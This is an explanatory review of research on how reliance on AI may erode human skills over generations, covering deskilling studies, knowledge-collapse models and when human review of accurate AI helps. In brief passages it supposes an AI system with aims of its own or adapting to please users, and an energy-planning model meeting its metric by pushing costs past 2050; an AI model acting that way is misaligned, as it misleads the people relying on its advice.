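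A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

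| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. The differences between the first and last phases were not statistically significant in either group. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped.

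However, the Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some deskilling. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

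### What fifteen minutes of help can do

Experiments with random assignment can separate the effect of AI from other changes, although most so far have been short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 participants. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, alone or with GPT-5. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so people using it could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

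| Experiment | Solved without AI, after using it | Solved by people who never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first version probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone bad at fractions could pass that test by copying GPT-5's answers. The second version screened people before they had any help, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six.

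In that second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. Participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this comparison can't establish that hints are harmless. Those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it, although both groups had worked without help. People who chose different approaches probably differed in ways that the pretest missed.

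The experiments don't establish that using AI reduced people's ability. Part of the gap may come from practice, because the comparison group had just practised on the earlier problems while many AI users had copied the answers. Some AI users may also have been annoyed to lose the help. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

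Liu and colleagues cite *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. When the students lost access to it, those who had used an ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than students who had never had one. A tutoring version designed to give hints instead of answers reduced the harm. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that well-designed AI teaching can also produce gains, citing a World Bank study in Nigeria. Students there used a chatbot in teacher-guided after-school sessions. The comparison students did not attend the sessions, so the gains may come partly from the extra teaching.

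### What years of use do

Evidence over longer periods is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, which covered just three months of AI use. De Jong notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions measures people within a single session. Some longer studies exist, but they mainly tracked how much people trusted or relied on the system, and a person's trust can be well placed while their own ability declines.

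The few longer studies have mixed results. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study by Upol Ehsan and colleagues in which cancer specialists became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without AI did not fall after the software was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years, so the study cannot show what the software contributed.

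Older kinds of automation provide some longer-term evidence. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues cite research that found heavy use of automation had weakened airline pilots' manual flying skills. This matters because pilots still need those skills when the automation fails, whereas an accountant can forget long division with little practical loss.

How people use AI may matter as much as how long they use it. De Jong cites research by Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert on chess players who had access to AI feedback. Some improved and others stagnated, depending on how they engaged with the feedback. As in the fraction experiments, the players chose their own approach, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between the players.

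## How reliance could build up over generations

Nobody has yet observed a generation that grew up with capable AI and then trained the next one. The experiments on individual skill loss lasted minutes or months. The case that reliance builds up over generations therefore rests on mathematical models, comparisons with older practices and a few early signs.

The proposed chain starts when AI does a task well and fewer people learn to do it unaided. Some years later, fewer people can teach the task or check the AI's work. Newcomers learn to ask the AI without learning the reasons for trusting it. Going back then becomes hard, because a society has to rebuild the skill with few teachers left.

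Suppose 1,000 people can check AI-read scans unaided, and each cohort trains 80% as many such checkers as the last. After five cohorts, 328 remain. If hospitals then reversed the decline so that each cohort trained 20% more checkers than the last, it would take seven cohorts to get back to 1,000.

The loss of reasons for trusting a system is harder to measure. A radiologist who read scans for years before the software arrived can compare its flags with that experience. A successor who trained with the software knows mainly that the department trusts it. That trust may be justified, and written test results can remain available after the people who ran the tests have left. But someone still has to notice when the results no longer apply, for example because the hospital has bought a new scanner.

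A long period without accidents may also make people careless. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models people who estimate the risk of a serious AI failure from how often they have seen one. If each new year counts for a tenth of their estimate, ten years without a failure lower it from 10% to 3.5%. In the model, the true risk rises over the same years, because people delegate more and fewer of them can catch errors. Meng accepts that ten such years would not necessarily reassure fully rational observers who understood the system. The model applies to people who judge only by recent experience, and a generation that has never seen a serious failure has no other experience to judge by.

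### What people learn for themselves and for everyone else

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) works out how a society could lose knowledge in this way. It distinguishes general knowledge, which a whole community shares, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. In medicine, how diseases work is general knowledge, and one patient's symptoms are context-specific knowledge.

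A doctor who puzzles over a difficult patient finds out what is wrong with that patient, and the profession learns slightly more about the disease. The diagnosis rewards the doctor's effort directly, but the knowledge about the disease mostly benefits other doctors and their patients, so the doctor has little reason to count it when deciding how hard to work. If an AI system supplies a good answer about the patient, the doctor loses most of the reason to make the effort, and the profession misses what it would have learned about the disease.

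The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error in people's estimates. Let X be the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of a person's knowledge of their own case. Then

Y = Y₀ + λe + τ

where Y₀ is what the person knows at the start, e is their effort, λ is how much a unit of effort teaches them, and τ is the precision that the AI system adds. The person's payoff is

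A·G(X) + B·G(X)·G(Y) − eᵅ/α

Here G is the chance that an estimate is close enough to the truth to be useful, A and B are the values of getting things right, and the last term is the burden of effort. The formula has no term for G(Y) alone, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that knowing one's own case is useless without general knowledge.

General knowledge carries over to the next period according to

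1/X′ = 1/(X + μNe) + D

where X′ is the next period's stock, N is the number of people who pool what they learn, and μ is how much each person's effort adds. D is how much the world changes in the meantime. New diseases and treatments make old medical knowledge less accurate, so the stock shrinks unless people keep learning.

People increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains them:

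B·λ·G(X)·g(Y) = eᵅ⁻¹

The function g is the slope of G, and it falls as Y rises. Better AI advice therefore reduces effort, because someone who already knows a lot about their case gains little from learning more. General knowledge increases effort, because it makes facts about the case more useful. The danger is a spiral in which less effort leaves less general knowledge, which makes effort less worthwhile.

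### When the decline feeds on itself

Whether the spiral ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the return to it falls. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, which is 1/(α − 1) in this model. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the return cuts effort by about 34%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that 4 is the threshold for collapse.

The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when little general knowledge is left. If the stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter, because there is less knowledge to keep up to date and each piece was less precise anyway. The return to effort also falls, by about 29%. With an elasticity of 2, people halve their effort, which is still more than enough to maintain the stock, so it recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little, so the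 stock shrinks further.

With an elasticity above 4, a community can therefore settle at either a large stock of general knowledge or none, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy the community loses all its general knowledge however much it starts with.

The following table shows the equations' long-run results for a hypothetical community of 10,000 people that starts with plenty of general knowledge. The elasticity is 5, Y₀ is 0.5, people gain only if they get both parts right, and the other constants equal 1.

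| Precision of AI advice (τ) | General knowledge, as a share of its maximum | Tipping point | General part right | Own case right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 96% | Below 0.1% | 67% | 52% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.5% | 64% | 60% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 53% | 6% | 53% | 66% | 35% |
| 0.45 | 35% | 15% | 45% | 67% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0% | None (every stock drains away) | 0% | 68% | 0% |

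Modestly precise AI advice helps, because people understand their own cases better and lose little general knowledge. In this example, the best precision is about 0.24. At 0.4 the benefit is gone, and above about 0.46 the community loses all its general knowledge. Yet at every stage each person does better by taking the advice than by ignoring it, because one person's refusal would not preserve the community's knowledge.

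The decline would be gradual rather than a sudden collapse if effort responded less. When the elasticity is below 4, there is no tipping point, and any community that starts with some general knowledge keeps some. But Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even then, the long-run benefit falls towards zero as the AI's advice becomes perfect, so a low elasticity would not make ever more accurate advice harmless.

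### Making AI less accurate on purpose

Based on the model, the proposed remedy is for a regulator to add random errors to AI advice so that people have a reason to keep learning. If the stock of knowledge had fallen too low, the regulator would first suppress the advice entirely until the stock recovered, then permanently allow advice up to the optimal level of accuracy.

The table shows why the order matters. If the community's stock had fallen to 3% of its maximum, cutting the AI's precision to 0.4 would come too late, because the tipping point at that precision is 6%. Cutting it to 0.2 would let the stock recover. MIT Stone Center's plain-language summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), describes the two-stage policy as necessary in general, but the paper itself omits the moratorium if the stock is still high enough.

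The calculation leaves out the harm done during the moratorium. Acemoglu and colleagues compare policies by their average benefit over an unlimited future, so a temporary loss doesn't affect the comparison, even if it lasts a century. Patients who received worse treatment during those years would reasonably object to ignoring that loss. A permanent cap would also harm some patients each year to benefit later ones, and justifying it would require much better evidence than a model whose main quantity nobody has measured.

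Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add that no developer wants to make its own product worse, and that countries would struggle to agree on a limit or verify it. They prefer the model's other remedy, sharing what people learn more widely. This raises N in the equations and always makes people better off in the model, but with diminishing returns. Once a community is very large, making it ten times larger raises the level of AI accuracy it can tolerate by only a fixed amount.

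### What the collapse model leaves out

Kallel and El Louadi call the elasticity of effort the key unknown, and they expect it to vary greatly between occupations. Doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and liability to protect, so they may keep learning even when a machine answers well. Someone who learns only to finish a task has less reason to keep learning. They suggest measuring the difference by following firms that adopt AI at different times and counting what their employees contribute to public repositories and documentation.

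The best early sign comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia in subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Both sites depend on the kind of public contribution that the model predicts people will stop making. But programmers may now be recording what they learn in company wikis or private chats, in which case some of the knowledge still exists but is no longer public.

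Another objection is that AI can add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and comparable models in mathematics and weather prediction. They say the collapse model assumes that AI adds no such knowledge, but this is true only of the basic version. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI supply a steady flow of general knowledge. The stock of knowledge then never reaches zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it if the flow stays the same. If the flow grows along with the accuracy, more accurate advice could raise the stock instead. Much then depends on whether people can understand and use what AI discovers.

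The assumption that advice is useless without general knowledge also does not always hold. An investor must interpret a recommendation, but a patient can benefit from the right tablet while knowing no medicine. An AI system that combines both kinds of knowledge and prescribes the tablet would keep helping its users after their own knowledge had gone. The danger in that case is that nobody could tell when the prescriptions were wrong.

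Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each cohort in the model consists of identical people who learn only for their own immediate benefit, and that no generations overlap. Real communities include older experts whose main work is to teach, edit and maintain standards. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whom some anthropologists credit with a central role in human evolution because they fed and taught other women's children as well as their own daughters' families. AI advice does not remove these experts' reason to contribute, because they were not working for the private benefit that AI replaces.

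Even a small number of experts would change the result. In the last row of the table, general knowledge vanishes. If experts added a constant 0.01 to what the community learns in each period, about 0.2% of what ordinary learning adds when the AI's precision is 0.2, the stock of general knowledge would settle at about 21% of its maximum instead of zero. Robbins is therefore right that complete collapse is a fragile prediction. But people would still get both parts right only 24% of the time, compared with 35% if they had no AI at all.

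### Where the next experts come from

Robbins's answer works only if new experts replace those who retire. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI could cut off the supply of new experts, a problem they call the "Missing Junior Loop". People become experts partly by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its entry-level jobs also removes the training of the people who would later check its machines. Senior staff can speed up this automation by turning their own experience into training data for AI.

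A firm may foresee a shortage of people who can check AI work and still have no financial reason to train them. Suppose a junior analyst costs $150,000 more over three years than an AI system that does the same work, and a trained checker is later worth $300,000 to an employer. If the analyst has a 40% chance of staying, the firm can expect to get back only $120,000, so it doesn't train anyone. Other firms make the same calculation and hope to hire experienced checkers from elsewhere, so eventually there are none to hire.

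Several things could maintain the supply of experts. Professional bodies can require trainees to do a minimum amount of unaided work, and governments can pay for it, as many already pay for part of doctors' training. Catalini and colleagues also expect AI-driven practice to help people reach mastery faster. A trainee radiologist could read thousands of old scans with confirmed diagnoses and learn the right answer to each within seconds, whereas an apprentice on a ward might wait months. That could be better training than the routine work it replaced. But this kind of practice requires a large collection of past cases with known outcomes, which exists for chest scans but not for fifty-year energy plans.

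### When a population cannot go back

The collapse model describes a shared stock of knowledge. Other models from 2026 describe individuals' skills and when people who have come to depend on AI could return to working without it.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, start with a single learner who faces many similar tasks. Practice builds skill, and delegating tasks to AI lets it decay. If the learner always delegates the same share p, their skill settles at one level wherever it started:

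long-run skill = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

Here full skill is 1, and Δ is the strength of forgetting compared with learning. If Δ is 2, someone who always delegates 30% of the work ends up at 54% of full skill.

The result changes when learners delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do. Some then reach full skill and stop delegating, while others lose their skill and delegate everything. A small difference at the start can determine which happens. Even an AI system half as good as a fully trained person can have this effect, because beginners compare it with their current work rather than with what they could achieve later. With more capable AI, more starting points lead to the loss of skill. A teacher could prevent that loss by fixing in advance how much of the work students may delegate, although their skill would still settle below its maximum.

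Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, study a population whose members copy whoever seems to be doing better. Unaided work is worth as much as the worker's skill, which is 1 for an expert. AI-assisted work is worth b − cx, where b is the basic benefit of AI, x is the share of people using it, and c is how much value their work loses because it looks like everyone else's. In the simplest case, average skill settles at 1 − x, so the advantage of using AI is

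b − 1 + (1 − c)x

When b = 0.6 and c = 0.25, a population where nobody uses AI and one where everyone does would both last. If nobody uses AI, experts earn 0.4 more than someone who tries it, so nobody has a reason to switch. If everyone uses it, people have lost their skills, and AI-assisted work earns 0.35 more than unaided work. If c were above 1, the loss of originality would outweigh the loss of skill, and the population would settle into a single pattern.

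A population can then be slow to change, whether most people rely on AI or most work without it. With a little random switching added, people in this model adopt AI in large numbers only when b rises to about 0.93, and give it up only when b falls to about 0.33. These thresholds are closer together when people keep their habits long enough for their skills to adjust. In one case they are 0.96 and 0.79. Those who still work unaided then remain good at it, and others can see the benefit. The drawback is that the population divides into experts and people who can do little without AI. A hospital divided this way could have a good average score while depending on a few doctors.

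Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, simplifies this model by leaving out the loss of originality, and still finds that a population can settle into either expert work or reliance on AI. Experts adopt AI only if it earns more than expert work. A return to expert work has to begin with a few people who give up AI when they have almost no skill left, and they must become good enough to attract imitators before they switch back. Whether they succeed depends on how fast they relearn. With Lambiotte's standard settings, a population returns once the benefit of AI falls below 0.32 of the value of expert work, or below 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. The speed at which people forget does not affect this threshold.

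Fast forgetting also lets a temporary advantage lock people in sooner. In one simulation, Lambiotte raised the benefit of AI from 0.6 to 1.2 and later returned it to 0.6, as might happen if a company offered low prices for a while. Every simulated population went back to unaided work when the increase lasted 15 units of time, but none did when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their habits about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months.

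*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) makes the strongest claim about irreversibility. In its simulations, skill falls steeply once AI reaches about 85% of expert ability. A few people leave at each step and newcomers start at the population's average skill, so a decline lowers the starting point of the next cohort. Fixing the newcomers' starting skill instead slowed the decline but led to a similar result.

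Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. Their equation only weakly supports this. If people stop delegating completely, skill H grows at the rate α(H + 0.01)(1 − H), where α is the speed of learning. Going from no skill to half of full skill takes about 4.6/α, only about twice as long as getting there from a tenth of full skill. Whether recovery takes years or centuries therefore depends mainly on α. They estimated α from school test scores in 15 countries, where much besides technology was changing. The harder problem in their model is that people with little skill have no reason to stop delegating.

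| Model | What makes two lasting outcomes possible | What would help people return |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Effort drops steeply when it pays less | Raising the shared stock above the tipping point |
| Huang and Vishnoi | Learners delegate more when AI beats their current work | Limiting how much they delegate |
| Frigerio and colleagues | Lost skill favours AI more than lost originality counts against it | Keeping more skill while using AI |
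| Lambiotte | Lost skill is enough by itself | Faster relearning |
| Park and colleagues | People delegate when AI is better, and learning needs some existing skill | Regular unaided practice, before skill is lost |

In all the models, dependence can outlast the conditions that caused it, but they were built to explore that possibility and do not estimate how likely it is. Park and colleagues call their threshold a hypothesis. By their measure, GPT-4 had already passed it in March 2023. No collapse has followed, though one could take longer than a few years to appear.

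The disagreement about forgetting affects how a hospital should spend its training money. If the speed of forgetting decides whether doctors can return to working without AI, most of the money should go to regular practice. If relearning decides it, as Lambiotte finds, good retraining courses could be a better use of the money. Park and colleagues calculate that doing one day's work in five without AI would raise long-run skill from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still less than a third of full skill. Two days in five would raise it to 0.53.

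### Practices that people inherit without the reasons

Long before AI, people depended on practices they could not explain. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that can release cyanide. Women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them.

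Someone who tried to work out which steps were necessary would probably get it wrong. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate poisoning, so the other steps seem unnecessary. But people who eat badly prepared manioc can develop goitres and nerve damage years later, when no one would connect the illness with a missing step. The Portuguese took the plant to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and Henrich notes that chronic cyanide poisoning was still a serious health problem in Africa hundreds of years later.

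Children seem ready to learn this way. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching* (2005), Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some useless taps with a stick. When the box was transparent and the taps plainly did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, but the children kept copying them. Psychologists call this over-imitation. It wastes effort on a simple box, but it would protect a child learning to prepare manioc.

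A tradition can improve without anyone understanding why it works. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019). Participants adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, and each passed their best settings on to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels became faster along the chain, but the participants' understanding of why did not improve.

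Traditional food preparation is the best precedent for deferring to opaque AI over generations. People lived for centuries on food whose preparation they could not explain, so a practice can be safe even when its users don't know the reasons for it. AI also has an advantage over tradition, because researchers can test it in controlled trials within months. Traditions also preserve mistakes, as when European doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years.

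The resemblance is weaker in other respects. The manioc method stayed much the same while generations lived with its results, whereas a company may replace an AI model several times a year. An AI system may also have aims of its own or adapt to please its users, which a recipe cannot do. Most importantly, Tukanoan women inherited a method they could use themselves and teach their daughters, even though they lacked the explanation for it. Someone who inherits only the habit of asking an AI system has neither the explanation nor the method, and loses the benefit as soon as the system fails.

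The manioc example is also a reason to keep some human habits that now look wasteful. A second reading of a scan that software has marked as normal may seem as pointless as leaving grated manioc for two days, since a busy department can drop it without any immediate harm. The harm might appear only years later, in cancers that nobody connects with the change.

### Why calculators were a smaller risk

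People have often feared that a new tool would ruin the mind. Kallel and El Louadi trace this worry back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Writing, printing and calculators turned out to extend what people could do, which Kallel and El Louadi see as a reason to be cautious about new alarms. But they argue that AI may be different because it replaces reasoning, while earlier tools mostly stored or transmitted the results of reasoning.

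Calculators do not fit that distinction well, because they also replaced a kind of reasoning. The more important difference is that people fully understand the rules a calculator follows, even if a particular user does not understand its circuits. Anyone who learned long division can check a calculator's division by hand, and schools still teach arithmetic, so each generation includes millions of people who could notice a faulty machine. The rules of arithmetic also stay the same when a manufacturer releases a new model.

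Calculators also take over only a small part of a problem. Someone who uses one for long division still has to decide what to divide and whether the answer makes sense, and can spend the time saved on harder mathematics. Park and colleagues tested this kind of shift in a version of their model with two skills. When AI could do only one of them, people who moved their practice to the other ended up slightly better off, but when AI could do both, they lost both skills however they divided their time.

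Losing a skill over generations is often harmless. Few people today can use a slide rule or log tables, but this matters little because other methods can confirm the same answers. The loss is more serious when the skill was the only independent way to check the machine's answers. A school that stopped teaching long division could start again next term with an old textbook, but a hospital that had lost its last radiologists who could read scans without AI would have the old scans and diagnoses and nobody to show trainees what to look for.

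## What human criticism adds when the machine is usually right

When a hospital pays radiologists to keep reading scans without AI, it hopes they will notice when the software is wrong. But if the software is right far more often than they are, most of their objections will be mistaken. The hospital then needs some reason to think it gains from hearing those objections.

### The case for contesting settled beliefs

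John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people can act confidently on an opinion only because others have been free to attack it and have failed. Silencing objections removes this reason for confidence, even if the opinion is true. Mill added that people who never hear a belief challenged forget the grounds for it and hold it as a "dead dogma, not a living truth". A radiologist who knows that the department trusts its software, but not why, holds a belief of this kind.

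In a 1960 lecture, the philosopher Karl Popper proposed asking "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?" instead of asking which sources of knowledge are best. He thought that no source was reliable enough to be exempt from criticism, and that a theory becomes acceptable by surviving tests it could have failed. For example, a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, no matter how many white swans people have seen. On this view, even when an AI system's excellent record gives people good reason to use it, they still have reason to look for its mistakes.

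Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side. He also expected people to stop disputing more and more questions as knowledge grew. He welcomed this on the whole, but wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents, so that students would still have to answer objections.

These arguments explain why a community needs critics, but they do not justify giving each critic the power to change the answer. Mill's critic has to persuade other people, and an objection that fails to persuade them does little damage. A doctor who overrules diagnostic software, by contrast, changes the patient's treatment before anyone has tested the objection.

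### How often a reviewer can afford to be wrong

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who overturns 40% of the errors corrects 20 answers. But the reviewer also sees 950 correct answers, and overturning 20 of those, or 2.1%, cancels the benefit.

In general, let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer overturns, and w the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review raises accuracy only if

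c·e > w·(1 − e), which gives w < c·e/(1 − e)

The next table applies this to a reviewer who always catches 40% of the errors.

| AI's error rate | Answers corrected per 1,000 | Largest share of correct answers the reviewer can overturn without lowering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 10% |
| 5% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 4 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.04% |

The condition also means that c/w must exceed the odds that the AI is right. With a 5% error rate, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a correct one, and with a 1% error rate, more than 99 times as likely. Reviewers therefore need to become more discerning as the AI improves, even though they get less practice and the remaining errors are probably harder to spot. A law that requires a person to review every answer does not ensure that the person can tell wrong answers from correct ones this well.

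The limit is looser when missed errors do more harm than false alarms. If correcting an error prevents ten times as much harm as wrongly overruling the machine causes, the 2.1% limit becomes 21%. That ratio could hold for a doctor who overrules a "normal" reading just by ordering another scan. The limit is tighter when a question has more than two possible answers, because the reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another.

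### How human-AI teams perform

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was the stronger partner, but better than people alone by 0.46 when people were stronger.

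In one experiment in their review, the AI was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying images of birds. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with help. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

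These experiments mostly used older AI, but newer systems have not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better partner working alone, although only 171 results could be used for the second comparison. Teams tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That is only a correlation, but it fits the overruling condition, because people who do their own part of the work have fewer chances to overrule the AI when it is right.

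*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes, to measure how people respond when they disagree with an AI. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

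The AI was right in 77% of cases on average. Combined with how often people disagreed with the AI, this accuracy implies that they overturned about 45% of its errors and 18% of its correct answers. At that error rate, overturning more than about 13% of the correct answers does more harm than good, so people's decisions were right only about 73% or 74% of the time. If they overturned the same shares of errors and correct answers from a system that was right 95% of the time, they would lower its accuracy to about 80%. They might defer more to a better system, but they would have to defer far more to avoid making its results worse.

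Even people who judge well when to overrule the AI may find few errors they can correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's answers with those of people recruited online, using questions about facts, long documents and deception. The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Always picking the correct answer when either had it would therefore have raised accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to 77.8%. A rule that chose between the two answers based on confidence reached only 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

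*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) proves that a team of a person and an AI would be at least as accurate as either partner if it weighed its evidence perfectly. It would be more accurate unless the AI's evidence already included everything the person knew. The losses in experiments therefore come from how people weigh the AI's answers against their own, and some teams avoid these losses.

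In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who could compare answers from two AI systems got 81.7% of questions right. Someone who always knew which of the two systems to pick would have scored about 75%. Participants knew only slightly more than a third of the answers themselves, and just 7.7% of their final answers differed from both AI answers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI to help review default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant does not respond. The reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and together they and the AI did better than the AI alone on most of the legal requirements they checked.

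### Criticism that needs no better judgment

A critic can also be useful without replacing any of the AI's answers. A hospital could audit a random sample of scans more thoroughly than it could afford to check all of them, for example by having three specialists read each scan and then following the patient for a year. Suppose it audits 200 of the 10,000 scans its software reads each month and investigates if it finds six or more errors. If the software's error rate has risen from 1% to 5%, the audit has about a 94% chance of triggering an investigation. If the rate is still 1%, the chance of a false alarm is under 2%. An audit that finds no errors sets only an upper limit on the error rate, by the 3/n rule. An auditor who makes a mistake wastes some time but does not change anyone's treatment.

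The auditors need better evidence than the ordinary reviewer has. If they wrongly marked 5% of correct readings as errors, they would report about ten errors a month even if the software made none.

People can also look for contradictions. If an AI system gives a 70% chance that energy plan A will cost less than plan B, and later a 60% chance that B will cost less than A, at least one figure is wrong. Noticing this takes no knowledge of energy. In one experiment from *Confirmation bias*, people questioned an older chatbot about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The chatbot was right 75% of the time and the people ended up right 71%, so on average they would have done better to defer. But they correctly answered 72 questions that the chatbot had got wrong when the researchers first asked it. In 40 of those cases, they had got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced the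 answer together by asking in different ways, or both.

This method cannot expose a consistent mistake. A system that always underestimates the cost of nuclear waste could still give coherent answers about every plan.

People can question the goal an AI was given even when they can't improve on its answer. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, point out that a model can score well on a technical measure that misses what people want from it. A system told to find the cheapest energy plan up to 2050 may put off the cost of dismantling power stations until after 2050. A resident can ask who will pay for that without having a better forecast than the system's. Even if the question is naive, the planners can answer it and keep the plan.

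People can compare a system's predictions with what happens, as Popper's black swan suggests. If the system predicts that the plan will cut household bills by a tenth within three years, people can check their old bills against their new ones. A single failure usually refutes very little, because most useful predictions are probabilities. If a system gives ten independent predictions a 90% chance each, three or more will fail about 7% of the time even if those probabilities are correct. With 100 such predictions, the chance of 20 or more failures is only about 0.2%. The comparison can also show that a system has become less accurate because the world has changed, which Marai and colleagues give as another reason to question models that have worked well. But the results come too late to help with irreversible decisions.

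Asking a second AI system may give quicker warning, since a disagreement is a reason to look more closely before acting. But people can read too much into agreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that assessed both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw the two assessments separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed. Participants still followed its advice more often when they saw the assessments agree, and seeing them disagree did not change their decisions.

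### Whether AI help only moves the deference one step back

People who cannot judge an AI system's answer may ask another AI system to criticise it. They then have to decide whether the criticism is right, and may need a third system for that. If they cannot judge any of the systems' work, they have deferred to the last one they asked.

The chain can stop at something people can check for themselves. They can run a program that an AI critic has faulted, or read a document that the critic says contradicts a claim. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged factual claims about which an AI assistant was unsure. When they saw only the evidence it had gathered, they were right on 79.3% of the claims it had judged correctly, compared with 61.5% without help. On the claims it had misjudged, the evidence did not lower their accuracy. Some other forms of help raised accuracy more when the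 assistant was right but lowered it when the assistant was wrong, and brought no overall gain.

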